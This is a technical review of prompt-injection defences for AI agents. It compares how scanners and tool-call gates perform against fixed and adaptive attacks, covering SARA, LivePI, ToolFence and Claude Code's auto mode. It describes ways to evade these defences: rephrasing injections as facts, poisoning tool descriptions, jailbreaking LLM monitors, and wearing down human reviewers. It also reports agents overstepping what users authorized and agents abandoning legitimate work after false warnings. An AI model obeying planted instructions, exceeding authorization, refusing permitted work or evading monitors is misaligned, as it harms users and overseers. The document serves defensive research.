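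Removing the history stopped the last two AgentDojo attacks but lowered utility under attack by 10 percentage points. Without the history, SARA can't confirm that a file identifier came from a legitimate search, so it rejects calls that the task needs.

An ordinary scanner couldn't take the probe's place without losing most of this benefit, because its score doesn't identify the suggested action or arguments. If an alert only switched on the review, the system could do no better on average than one that reviews every side-effecting call, which had an ASR of 3.37 percent on AgentDojo. It would probably do worse, because the scanner would miss some injections and the resulting calls would go unreviewed. For a rough figure, suppose the scanner catches 82 percent of injections, like the best one in Liu's AgentDojo tests, and its misses are as likely to fool the agent as its catches. ASR would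 then be about

0.82 × 3.37% + 0.18 × 15.79% ≈ 5.6%.

Such an alert would reduce the number of reviews but wouldn't stop more attacks. SARA's developers didn't test this combination, or one that keeps the probe's trigger but discards its records.

The SARA paper also doesn't report how often the probe labels clean tool outputs ACTIONABLE. The rate could be high on tasks like AgentDyn's, which all contain at least one helpful instruction. If the probe labeled nearly every output ACTIONABLE, its records would still be useful, but using it as a trigger would save very little work.

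### The price in tokens, and attacks that the tests leave out

SARA roughly doubled the text the models had to process. On AgentDojo's attack tasks, the average input rose from 13,540 to 25,860 tokens per task, and on AgentDyn's from 19,740 to 43,610. On AgentDojo, SARA's own checks used 8,850 tokens, and the agent used about 3,500 more than it did without SARA, partly because it had to plan again after rejections. ClawGuard used 18,650 tokens in total on AgentDojo, and AIRGuard used 15,770. SARA might add less processing on clean tasks, since a CLEAN session needs no reviews, but the probe still has to read every output.

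The attacks were static and were not designed to get past SARA. Each of the four wordings is an open demand for an action, which is what the probe is meant to detect. An attacker who knew about the probe could try phrasing the request as a fact, such as "The auditor receives a copy of every quarterly report".

The models were also small or fairly old. The experiment used GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, had an ASR of only 4.02 percent on AgentDojo without a defence, because it often failed to carry out tool calls, including the attacker's. With SARA, its ASR was still 1.64 percent.

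SARA has fewer attacks to prevent on these benchmarks when the agent runs on a newer model. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all 194 AgentDojo attacks in Zhao and colleagues' tests without any defence. On AgentDyn, Li and colleagues measured an ASR of 5.0 percent for GPT-5.1 and 0.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 using the attack wording that stresses importance. Adding SARA to such a model would mean extra tokens and rejected calls on every task, with almost no benefit against these particular attacks.

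Some attacks still work on newer models, but SARA doesn't cover all of them. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on MCPTox, a benchmark of attacks through malicious tool providers, 35.62 percent of attacks on an undefended GPT-5.4 succeeded. These providers can hide instructions in a tool's description, but SARA treats tool definitions as trustworthy.

SARA's scope also excludes attacks that only falsify data. Suppose someone replaces Alice's address in the contact list with their own. The entry doesn't call for any action, so the probe has nothing to record and the session stays CLEAN. Even if another text triggered a review, the false address could look like a legitimate result of looking up Alice, and the report would go to the attacker.

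## Tests of other defences that scan and authorize

SARA's probe looks for text that urges an action, whether or not the text is malicious. Developers are more likely to have an ordinary prompt-injection scanner, so it matters whether a gate also benefits from its alerts. The defence in *LivePI* passes scanner results to a gate, and its tests use a real machine. Other teams have tested scanners and gates that work separately, or a gate with no scanner.

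### A linked scanner and gate on a live machine

*LivePI* tests OpenClaw, an agent that works with a user's own files and accounts, on a rented server. The agent has working Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram test accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. Each of the 169 attack cases combines a place where the attacker can write, a style of attack and one of five goals: emailing wallet files to the attacker, disabling the firewall, running a downloaded script, forwarding a summary of the inbox or transferring cryptocurrency.

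An attack counted as successful if the planted content influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. GPT-5.3 judged this from the record of each run, and the team checked evidence such as sent emails and transactions. These are the attack success rates without the defence.

| Where the attacker writes | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
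|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local document | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Online tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

Group-chat attacks worked every time. OpenClaw gives messages from group members the same role marker as the owner's requests, so there was little to indicate to the model that they were data. Much of this weakness therefore lies in the host program. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted nearly all the other attacks. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded against it, 15 came through group chats and 2 through repositories.

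The defence's scanner searches text for six families of patterns, including orders to ignore earlier instructions, requests for secrets and false claims of authority. It uses the matches to produce a score and a verdict of allow, review or block. When the agent later proposes a call, one of the gate's rules blocks it if the scanner's verdict was "block" or its highest score exceeds the block threshold. The rule applies the same test for review, using the review verdict and threshold.

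Other rules check the call's arguments, its cost and whether the session has already accessed sensitive data. The gate applies the strictest result, so an alert can make its decision stricter but never more lenient. The scanner rule applies regardless of which call the suspicious text concerns, so an alert on the quarterly report would hold up both emails.

With GPT-5.3-Codex as the agent, 46 of the 169 attacks succeeded without the defence and none succeeded with it. The team then ran 123 harmless tasks from PinchBench, a benchmark for OpenClaw agents. The gate sent 8 of the 899 tool calls to review and blocked 1, interrupting 1.00 percent of calls. These interruptions could have affected up to 9 of the 123 tasks, or about 7 percent. The team reports no completion rates for these tasks, so the effect on users' work is unclear.

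This result doesn't show that the link between scanner and gate mattered, because *LivePI* gives only the total number of attacks stopped. It doesn't report how many each layer stopped, or how many were blocked and how many were sent for review. The figure of zero also holds only if reviewers refuse every attacker's call they are sent.

The attacks suggest that the gate's other rules stopped many of them. In the repository attacks, malicious code runs when the agent imports a package, so the scanner has no planted instruction to find. The gate presumably stopped the command that installed or imported the package. The group-chat attacks were plain requests, for example to summarize recent emails and forward the summary to an outside address. None of the six pattern families obviously covers that request. These two kinds of attack account for 19 of the 46 that the defence had to stop.

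The team also wrote seven extra rules for the test, covering wallets, firewall settings, email, credentials, sensitive documents, external sharing and system configuration. These closely match the attackers' goals. For instance, four of the five goals involve sending an email, and the email rule triggers a review when the agent reads or sends email. A gate with these rules might have scored zero without any scanner.

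The extra rules also make the 1.00 percent figure hard to generalize. *LivePI* acknowledges that they don't cover many of the tools PinchBench uses, and that interruptions may increase where an agent handles more sensitive resources. For example, someone whose agent answers email all day would probably have to approve far more than 1 percent of its calls.

### Layers that work separately

ClawGuard, one of the gates in the SARA comparison, includes a "content sanitizer" that replaces secrets such as API keys with placeholders, both in the agent's calls and in the tool outputs. This could keep a key from reaching an attacker, but the sanitizer does not scan for injections, so it would leave the planted line in the quarterly report untouched.

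The gate checks each call against lists of permitted and forbidden tools, file paths and network addresses. An LLM derives most of the entries from the user's request, and the user confirms them before the agent starts. The gate blocks a call if any part of it matches a forbidden entry, and allows it if every relevant part matches a permitted one. Any other call needs the user's approval.

ClawGuard scans one kind of text, skill packages. Before the agent first uses a package, an LLM reads it and accepts or rejects it. If the LLM accepts the package, it passes no warning to the gate, so the scan does not inform tool-call authorization.

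With GPT-5.4 as the agent, Zhao and colleagues' defence reduced ASR from 29.76 to 5.95 percent on SkillInject. On MCPTox, where the attacks are in tool descriptions that the skill check doesn't read, ASR fell from 35.62 to 12.79 percent. The gate can therefore greatly reduce ASR without the skill check. How much the check adds on SkillInject is unknown, because the main results don't include a version of the defence without it.

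On harmless web, operating-system and coding tasks, agents kept 87.4 percent of their original completion rate on average when the team denied every request for approval, as it did in the security tests. Allowing up to three approvals per task raised this to 95.1 percent. But a user may also approve a request they should have denied, and the security tests don't cover this.

No gate could have stopped some of the remaining failures. One skill told the agent to give sustainable-energy websites a high score without reviewing them, and another told it to promote natural remedies when editing health documents. The agent can obey such instructions without making a suspicious call, so only a check on the text could catch them. ClawGuard's skill check evidently didn't, perhaps because the instructions read like company policy.

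Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, separate the layers more clearly. They built a system of six cooperating agents, using models from 2024, to analyse financial documents, and attacked it in 14 ways with 50 texts each. They counted an attack as successful if it made an agent act outside its permitted scope.

Two of their four defences correspond to a scanner and a gate. The sanitizer checks every message that enters or leaves an agent, partly with a classifier that looks for instructions. Restricted tool access limits each agent to the tools for its role. The other two defences are a monitor for unusual communication patterns and cryptographic signatures on messages between agents. The table gives ASR by attack route.

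| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Coordinating agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the system prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitizer | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Restricted tool access | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Communication monitor | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

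The sanitizer protected far better against injections in tool outputs than restricted tool access did. However, restricted tool access is a weak authorization check because it covers which tool an agent uses but not the arguments. An agent with permission to send email could still write to any address.

All four defences together did better than the sanitizer alone, so the other layers stopped some attacks that it missed. If the defences' misses were independent, the ASR for tool outputs would be

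43% × (9.5/43) × (34/43) × (38/43) ≈ 6.6%.

The measured 4.6 percent is slightly better, but only by about 4 attacks in 200. This is modest evidence that different kinds of layers can each add protection, at least against a fixed set of attacks.

Paul and Nandy report that overall ASR fell from 31.2 to 4.2 percent. The figures for the four routes average 3.2 percent when weighted by the number of attack types, so the published total may contain an error. They also report that the classifier wrongly flags 2.3 percent of harmless messages. In their example workflow of 15 messages, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 29 percent if the errors were independent. They don't measure how many harmless tasks the system still completes. The sanitizer's alerts don't change which tools an agent may use.

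### How far a gate gets without a scanner

SIEVE has no scanner, so it gives an idea of how much is left for a scanner's alert to stop when the gate is good. Ordinary code passes any call that matches SIEVE's plan and sends the rest to a scored review, including calls with an argument that the code can't check against the plan. For example, if the user asked the agent to send the report to "whoever the meeting notes mention", the plan could point only to the notes as a whole, not to a particular recipient.

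The review uses the score

score = 0.7*C* + 0.1*S* + 0.1*R* + 0.1(1 − *K*).

Here *C* is an LLM's rating of whether the task needs the call, *S* is the similarity between the request and the agent's stated reason, *R* is the reliability of the source and *K* is the risk of the tool. The LLM's rating largely decides the outcome. On harmless tasks, reviewing every monitored call took 3.60 reviews per task, and checking with code first reduced this to 2.05. Agents completed 97.5 percent of these tasks either way.

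Liang and colleagues compared SIEVE with a scanner and with MELON on AgentDojo, using DeepSeek-V3.1 as the agent.

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.69% | 81.67% | 11.99% |
| Scanner alone | 53.61% | 42.97% | 2.27% |
| MELON | 72.16% | 43.76% | 0.16% |
| SIEVE | 87.63% | 86.43% | 0.34% |

The scanner appears to be ProtectAI's 2024 model, which raises many false alarms on AgentDojo, so a newer scanner would probably reduce utility less. Still, a scanner could lower SIEVE's ASR by at most 0.34 percentage points on these attacks.

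AgentLure is harder because its attacks imitate legitimate parts of the task. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the agent, SIEVE reduced ASR from 33.1 to 5.94 percent, or 19 successes in 320 attacks. Liang and colleagues found that all 19 succeeded because the user had told the agent to follow instructions in an outside source whose contents the attacker had replaced. In one case, the user asked the agent to carry out the action item in a calendar event, and the attacker had replaced that item with a request to share a budget file with an outsider.

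A scanner might not help much here either. The planted text is an ordinary request where the user expects one, and the genuine text is gone. Telling planted text from genuine text takes outside evidence, such as an authenticated copy of the event.

SIEVE was also tested against a limited adaptive attack. Kimi K2.6 received the user's task, the original attack, SIEVE's scoring policy and threshold, and the record of how SIEVE had judged that attack. It then rewrote the attack once to make the unauthorized action seem necessary. The attack success rate rose from 5.94 percent (19 successes) to 7.5 percent (24 successes). The attacker could change only the wording and could not learn from a failed rewrite, so a persistent attacker might do considerably better.

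In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) tested another gate of this kind against several scanners on four benchmarks. ToolFence turns the user's request into permissions, each of which specifies a tool, the source of each sensitive argument and the number of uses allowed. For the quarterly report, it might permit one email to Alice with the file that the search found. Code checks each call against these permissions, and a separate LLM can grant a new permission if the task needs a step that the original plan left out.

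The argument checks provide much of the protection. Removing them raised the attack success rate from 5.1 to 24.0 percent for Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, a benchmark that includes attacks through an agent's stored memory. Removing the option to grant new permissions hardly changed the attack success rate, but it lowered utility under attack from 44.3 to 35.8 percent.

One of the scanners, PromptArmor, uses an LLM to find suspicious content and clean it up before the agent reads it. The table below compares it with ToolFence when Qwen3-max is the agent. The last column is an estimate, calculated by multiplying ToolFence's ASR by the share of otherwise successful attacks that still succeed with PromptArmor.

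| Benchmark | No defence | PromptArmor alone | ToolFence alone | Both, if their misses are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 21.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ASB | 40.2% | 24.2% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| MCPTox | 38.1% | 22.4% | 6.1% | 3.6% |
| AgentLAB | 76.3% | 60.3% | 29.4% | 23.2% |

Li and colleagues leave testing the scanner and ToolFence's gate together to future work. The true attack success rates could be higher if both miss the same attacks, or lower if linking them helps the gate use the scanner's alerts. Testing on AgentDojo can't settle this, since ToolFence alone already stops every attack there. AgentLAB would be a better test. Its attacks spread their instructions over several records that the agent reads during a long task, which still defeats the gate fairly often. These attacks are also harder for the scanner to detect, because each record may look harmless by itself.

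### Reading an instruction and acting on it

A scanner reads a tool output before anyone knows what the agent will do with it. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) measured how well a model's internal activations predict an unauthorized action at different moments. In its main tasks, a single fact, such as a line in a policy, determines whether an action is allowed. These tasks contain no injections.

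Right after the agent read this fact, a simple classifier on its activations could barely predict whether it would break the rule (AUROC 0.58, where 0.5 is chance). The AUROC was 0.94 once the agent had reasoned about its next step but had not yet written the tool call.

A scanner can detect an injected instruction, but whether the agent follows it may become clear only when the agent plans a call. Fayyazi and colleagues tested their method on AgentDojo. When the classifier raised an alarm, the system adjusted the model's activations and regenerated the step. The attack success rate fell from 11.7 to 5.7 percent for Gemma-4 and from 28.5 to 17.5 percent for gpt-oss, with little effect on benign utility. The method needs access to the model's internals, which developers who use a hosted model usually don't have.

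A test of scanners and gates is more informative if it records whether the agent tried to follow each injection, because an alert can't prevent a harmful call that the agent was never going to make.

### The missing comparison

None of these tests compares a linked scanner and gate with the same scanner and gate working separately.

| Defence | Gate alone | Scanner alone | Both, no link | Both, linked |
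|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LivePI* | No | No | No | Yes |
| ClawGuard | On MCPTox | No | On SkillInject | No |
| Paul and Nandy | Yes | Yes | With two other layers | No |
| SIEVE | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| ToolFence | Yes | Yes | No | No |

SARA's ablation comes closest to isolating the link between scanner alerts and authorization, but its probe supplies more information than an ordinary alert. ClawSentry's tests don't isolate the link because they never remove the injection signal. An experiment that does so would need four conditions.

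1. The gate works alone, and nothing scans the tool outputs.
2. The scanner works alone, and every proposed call runs.
3. Both work, but the gate doesn't receive the alerts.
4. Both work, and the gate receives the alerts.

The difference between conditions 3 and 4 measures the effect of the link, and the difference between 1 and 3 measures what the scanner adds as a separate layer. These comparisons work only if the system treats flagged text the same way in conditions 2, 3 and 4, for instance by attaching a warning. If condition 3 deleted the text and condition 4 left it in place, the difference between them would mix the effect of the link with the effect of deletion.

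All four conditions should use the same agent, tasks and attacks, and there should be enough attacks that the gate misses some. Small benchmarks can't detect small improvements. If no attack succeeds in 169 independent trials, the true ASR could still be as high as 1.8 percent. Reliably distinguishing an ASR of 2 percent from one of 1 percent would take around 2,300 attacks per condition, though using the same attacks in each could reduce that number.

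The conditions also need equal false-alarm rates, because almost any gate can stop more attacks by interrupting more harmless work. Suppose a gate alone has an ASR of 3 percent and interrupts 2 percent of harmless tasks, while the linked system has an ASR of 2 percent and interrupts 4 percent. The scanner may have helped, or the gate might have done just as well alone with a stricter threshold. The researchers should adjust each condition on separate harmless tasks until all four interrupt the same share, before running the attacks. They should also use the same reviewer throughout, since counting every review as a stopped attack would give a gate a better score for asking often.

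Some gates use fixed rules and have no threshold to adjust. For these, the researchers could add a control that gives the gate the same number of alerts but attaches them to tool outputs at random. If random alerts stop as many attacks as the scanner's alerts, the gain comes from the extra reviews and not from what the scanner detected.

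## Tests with attackers who adapt to the defence

Most attack success rates so far come from fixed attack texts, though SIEVE tested a single rewrite of each attack. Stronger tests let the attacker learn how a defence works, try many versions of an attack and keep whatever succeeds.

### What fixed attacks leave out

The mean attack success rate (ASR) over several attacks does not show how often the best one succeeds. Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with six attack wordings and reported the mean ASR. Suppose five wordings never work and the sixth works 30 percent of the time. The mean is 5 percent, but an attacker who knows which wording works succeeds 30 percent of the time.

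An attacker can also try again. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments. An adaptive attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, the attack would succeed about 99 percent of the time with a hundred attempts, so some cases evidently resist much better than others. A developer who saw only the one-attempt figure would still badly underestimate how often repeated attempts succeed.

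Fixed attacks may miss the weak part of a defence. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) built two gates that check the arguments of tool calls, one with simple code and one with more careful code. Against fixed attacks on a real agent running Qwen2.5-7B, the two gates had ASRs of 21 and 22 percent. In a simulation where the attacker could make up to 25 attempts and vary the arguments, ASR was 85 percent with the simple gate and 31 percent with the careful one.

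Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that many developers also train or tune their defences on known attacks and rely on the defences to generalize. A defence built this way can score well on those attacks and fail on new ones.

### Scanners under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences with automated attacks and a competition with over 500 participants. The attack success rate was above 90 percent against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

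Four of the defences were scanners. ASR exceeded 90 percent against ProtectAI's scanner, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and reached 71 percent against PIGuard. PIGuard may have stopped more attacks partly because it flags so much, including many harmless outputs in Liu's tests. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections looked harmless, so a scanner could not catch them without raising many more false alarms. Combining several scanners did not solve the problem.

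The automated attacker could see each scanner's score, which someone planting text on a public web page normally can't. But human competitors also produced 123 successful injections under the strictest setting. These October 2025 results don't cover the 2026 scanners in Liu's tests. Horizon-Labs, for example, has been shown here to do well only against fixed attacks.

An attack counted as successful only if it passed the scanner and made the agent act. A 90 percent ASR therefore replaces the first two terms of the earlier formula, the chance that the scanner misses the attack and the chance that the agent follows it. With a gate that allows 5 percent of the resulting calls, overall ASR would be 0.90 × 0.05, or 4.5 percent, instead of the earlier 0.27 percent. The gate would provide nearly all the remaining protection, and it might allow more than 5 percent of calls if the attacker also adapted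 to it.

### A strict gate with and without a scanner

Aljumaily and colleagues came close to testing the combination under adaptive attack. Their strictest gate limits each call to what the user's task needs and stops confidential data from leaving. They compared this gate, a scanner, and the two together, but the gate never received the scanner's alerts. The scanner was the agent's own model, prompted to act as a classifier, and the system also marked untrusted text to help the model recognize it.

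They ran real agents on two small models, with 156 attack attempts per defence and model.

| Defence | ASR, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Benign utility, Qwen2.5-1.5B | ASR, Qwen2.5-7B | Benign utility, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 50% | 86% | 99% |
| Scanner and marking | 10% | 37% | 0% | 100% |
| Gate | 1% | 71% | 8% | 99% |
| Both | 0% | 44% | 0% | 100% |

Every attack that got past the gate came from one task. The user had asked for a report on a pressure reading, and the attacker wanted the report to be false. The gate allowed the call because the user had authorized it. The scanner could still help because it examined the text that prompted the false report.

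On the smaller model, adding the scanner and marking to the gate reduced benign utility from 71 to 44 percent. The gate alone had raised utility, because this model often made unauthorized calls of its own. The larger model lost no utility. All these attacks were fixed in advance, so the zeros aren't evidence that the combination would stop an attacker who adapted to the scanner.

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated adaptive attacks. Within 25 attempts, the attacker always beat the scanner alone, but succeeded in only 8 percent of cases against the gate, with or without the scanner. The scanner's failure follows largely from the simulation's assumption that it gets weaker with each attempt. The real runs also gave reason to doubt that assumption, since compounding the measured success rates over ten attempts gave 38 percent against the smaller model's scanner and zero against the larger model's.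 The more useful result is that once an attacker can evade the scanner, a gate that works independently of it is still as strong as it was alone.

Narisetty and colleagues tested a gate called Progent without a scanner. Progent's code checks each tool call against a list of permissions, but an LLM writes the list and can extend it after reading tool outputs. With Qwen2.5-7B as the agent on part of AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. An adaptive attack on the LLM that updates the permissions succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time.

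The attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the new wording made the agent less likely to obey, which would lower ASR regardless of the gate. They wrote the attack by hand and used one small model, and they work for a company that builds agent security tools. Progent also reduced utility under attack from 45.2 to 27.1 percent and required about 15 times as many LLM calls per task.

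### Scanners and gates that read the attacker's text

A small classifier can misjudge a planted line, but it can't follow instructions. If the scanner is an LLM, an attacker can also use the line to instruct it to reach a particular verdict.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured this in a related setting, where security teams use LLMs to analyse logs of network activity and an intruder can write into some of the log fields. They gave GPT-4o mini 200 synthetic logs in each test condition. Of these, 120 recorded an attack, and they added text to those logs that was meant to hide it.

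With no defence, false claims of authority made the model label 68 percent of the malicious logs as benign. Marking the fields as untrusted data reduced this to 15 percent. Adding a filter for suspicious phrases gave 22 percent, and restricting the model's answers to fixed labels gave 33 percent. Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never worked, so a test that used only those would have made the model look safe.

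The restricted answers matter for a gate that receives only a score, because the attacker's wording may already have influenced it. Summaries were even riskier, since text that imitated the log's structure distorted 96 percent of them without a defence and 38 percent with restricted output.

These figures come from one older model and fixed attack templates, and the model was tested on detecting intrusions, not injections. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports a similar weakness in models built for safety checks. It tested four of them on records of agent sessions that contained injections, and attributes their low detection rates to the injection text effectively jailbreaking them. On customer-service sessions from τ-bench, the strictest model caught only 20.8 percent of the malicious records.

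A gate can have the same weakness. MELON stopped nearly all the fixed attacks in the SARA experiment, but it has this weakness because its second run of the agent also reads the planted text. Nasr and colleagues reached an attack success rate of 76 percent against MELON without using any knowledge of the defence, and 95 percent with full knowledge.

| Gate | What reads the planted text | ASR under adaptive attack |
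|---|---|---|
| MELON | A model, as part of every check | 76–95% |
| Progent | An LLM that updates the permissions, but not the code that applies them | 2.6% |
| Aljumaily and colleagues' strictest gate | Nothing in the gate | 8%, simulated |

These results can't rank the defences because the attacks differed too much. MELON was tested against an extensive automated search and Progent against one handwritten template. The results are still consistent with the earlier point that the attacker's wording can't change the decision of a gate that compares recipients in code.

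A gate that never reads the planted text can still have faulty code or incomplete rules. Aljumaily and colleagues tried 33 effective attack variants on their gates. A simple list of permitted tools would have let 27 through, the simple argument checks 18, the careful argument checks 6 and the strictest gate 1. Such a gate also has trouble with requests like "Send the report to the people who need it", because something has to read the documents to find out who those people are.

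### Alerts caused on purpose

An attacker may want to stop the user's work instead of stealing anything. In that case, the attacker wants the scanner to raise an alert.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, generated harmless-looking inserts of about 30 characters that made Llama Guard 3, a classifier for unsafe content, block over 97 percent of ordinary user requests. Their attacker had the classifier's parameters and could change the template that the user's software adds to each request. An attacker who can only write in a document has less control, and Llama Guard isn't an injection scanner, so the figure doesn't directly apply to scanners that check documents for injections.

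*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) tested whether false warnings in documents and other untrusted content could make an agent abandon legitimate work. The table shows the share of 51 tasks that the agent completed without the warning but failed with it.

| Agent | Normal instructions | Instructions to put caution first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
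| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Gemini completed 96 percent of the clean tasks under both sets of instructions, so a test without an attacker would have missed the problem. The experiment did not use a separate scanner, but the result is a reason to be careful with systems that respond to an alert by telling the agent to be cautious, because an attacker who triggers the alert might also make the agent refuse.

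Suppose the attacker adds a line to the quarterly report just to set off the scanner. If the alert blocks every side-effecting call for the rest of the session, Alice doesn't get the report. The agent also can't book a meeting or answer an unrelated email if the user later asks it to. The user may have to start a new session without knowing which file triggered the alert.

If the alert applies only to the action that the text suggests, the attacker gains much less. If a line asks for a copy to go to an outside address, the alert would block that email, but the email to Alice and the meeting would go ahead. ToolFence shows the same pattern without a scanner. In Li and colleagues' example, it refuses two calls that would send money and data to an attacker, and the agent then makes the payment the user wanted.

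The attacker could respond by suggesting an action they want the gate to block, such as sending the report to Alice. The gate therefore also has to allow anything the user clearly authorized, as SARA's rule on suggested arguments does for a recipient the user named.

Checking a warning against a more reliable source can also help. Xiao told agents to look for confirmation in official records or in the content itself, and labelled each source with how much to trust it. On 15 document tasks with false warnings, completion rose from 13–33 percent under the cautious instructions to 73–100 percent. Gains were smaller on 16 publishing tasks, where GPT-5.4 improved only from 31 to 38 percent. The method depends on the official records being correct, and some agents still disclosed confidential data in separate tests.

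Sending flagged calls to a person avoids an automatic block, but an attacker can wear the reviewer down with repeated requests. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, this eventually got a harmful call approved every time when there was no further check after the reviewer. Denying all requests after the first one or two limited the damage. They measured how much this limit hindered users only on tasks without an attack, where the effect was small. An attacker who wanted to block work could deliberately use up the allowed requests, and the system would then refuse the user's own calls.

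### Whether an imperfect scanner should count

Critics of scanners argue that security should not depend on a check that a determined attacker can get past. Narisetty and colleagues write that a defence that becomes almost certain to fail under repeated attempts "reduces incidents; it does not bound them". They point out that parameterised queries solved SQL injection, not better detection of malicious queries. An organization that trusts its scanner might also give an agent more access than it otherwise would.

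Defenders reply that many attackers aren't determined. Nasr and colleagues, who broke every scanner they tested, still call scanners "useful—but limited" because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. Narisetty and colleagues likewise accept them as one layer among several. An attacker who has to try many versions on the operator's system also gives the operator more chances to notice, but if anyone can download the scanner, the attacker can practise in private.

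The two positions are compatible if the gate never relaxes its checks because the scanner raised no alert. An alert can then add a check, but a missed injection still faces the full gate. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a related design, in which reading any untrusted content triggers human review of later calls that the gate would allow. Against an agent that always obeys the attacker, this reduced ASR from 23.1 to 8.7 percent. When the tracking of untrusted content failed completely, harm rose only to the level seen with the gate alone.

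SARA doesn't meet this condition, because it relies on its probe to trigger the full review. If an attacker could reliably evade the probe, the version without it would probably be safer. A developer could combine the strengths of both versions by reviewing every call that has side effects and using the probe's records as extra evidence, though this would mean more reviews in clean sessions.

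## Claude Code's auto mode: figures from a deployed system

Claude Code's auto mode runs both a scanner and a gate, and Anthropic has published the gate's error rates from real use. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes the design. Auto mode was optional then, but it became the default on most plans in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions have started in auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283.

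### Where the alert goes

The scanner reads file contents, web pages, shell output and responses from external tools before they enter the agent's context. If a text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the agent still receives all of it, but the scanner adds a warning that the content is suspect and that the agent should return to what the user asked for.

The gate is a separate LLM (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the March version). It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and decides whether the next call may run. Before that, the software removes the agent's own messages and all tool outputs. Anthropic doesn't describe the scanner's alert as an input to the gate. In the published design, an alert can therefore change which call the agent proposes, but not the gate's decision on that call.

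If the agent ignores a warning about the planted line in the quarterly report and tries to email the outside address, the gate receives the user's request, the search, the file read and the proposed email. With that information, it should be able to block this email and allow the one to Alice, with or without an alert.

Auto mode can also warn the agent about work it delegates to subagents, which are agents that each take on part of a task. The gate checks the assignment when the main agent hands it over, because the subagent receives it as if it were a user's request. When the work is finished, the gate reviews everything the subagent did, in case it read an injection. If the gate finds a problem in this review, the main agent gets the results with a warning attached.

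### Why the gate gets no tool outputs

The gate can't follow a planted instruction that it never receives. Anthropic calls withholding such text the gate's primary defence against injection and argues that the gate rarely needs to see it. For example, if a file tells the agent to send the project's secret keys to a web address for "validation", the gate doesn't need to see the file, because sending the keys violates the user's intent whatever prompted it. The software also removes the agent's own messages, because a misguided agent might otherwise persuade the gate that the user had implicitly approved the call.

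Anthropic also tried giving the gate other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made the gate worse at catching calls that exceeded the user's request. A gate that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

The drawback is that the gate can't trace where an argument came from. In Anthropic's example, the user never mentions "job abc123", so the gate can't determine whether the agent found that name in a query result or made it up. This matters little for the email to Alice, but it matters a lot for a request like "Send the report to the people who need it", where the gate can't distinguish an address on the company's distribution list from one in the planted line.

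An alert would help the gate most with ambiguous requests like this. The software could notify the gate that the agent had read a suspicious text, without passing on the text, and the gate could then be stricter about recipients the user hadn't named.

Anthropic has since begun to give the gate selected facts, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The gate now receives the type of destination for a code upload (public, private or trusted) and the state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. The scanner's alert still goes to the agent as a warning.

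### Three tiers and two stages

Many calls run without the gate's LLM ever judging them. Auto mode sorts calls into three tiers.

1. Read-only tools, such as file reads and text searches, run immediately. So do calls that the user's own settings allow, except that auto mode suspends settings broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
2. Edits to files inside the project directory also run immediately, on the grounds that the developer can review them later with version control.
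3. The LLM judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests, external tools and files outside the project.

For the third tier, the LLM first gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the verdict is to block, the same model processes the same input again and reasons before deciding. The default policy has more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying data, sending internal data outside, weakening security and bypassing review. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorized, so a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't permit a mass deletion.

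Anthropic tested the gate on three sets of actions. One set, the overeager actions, contains real cases in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized.

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless calls blocked (FPR) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
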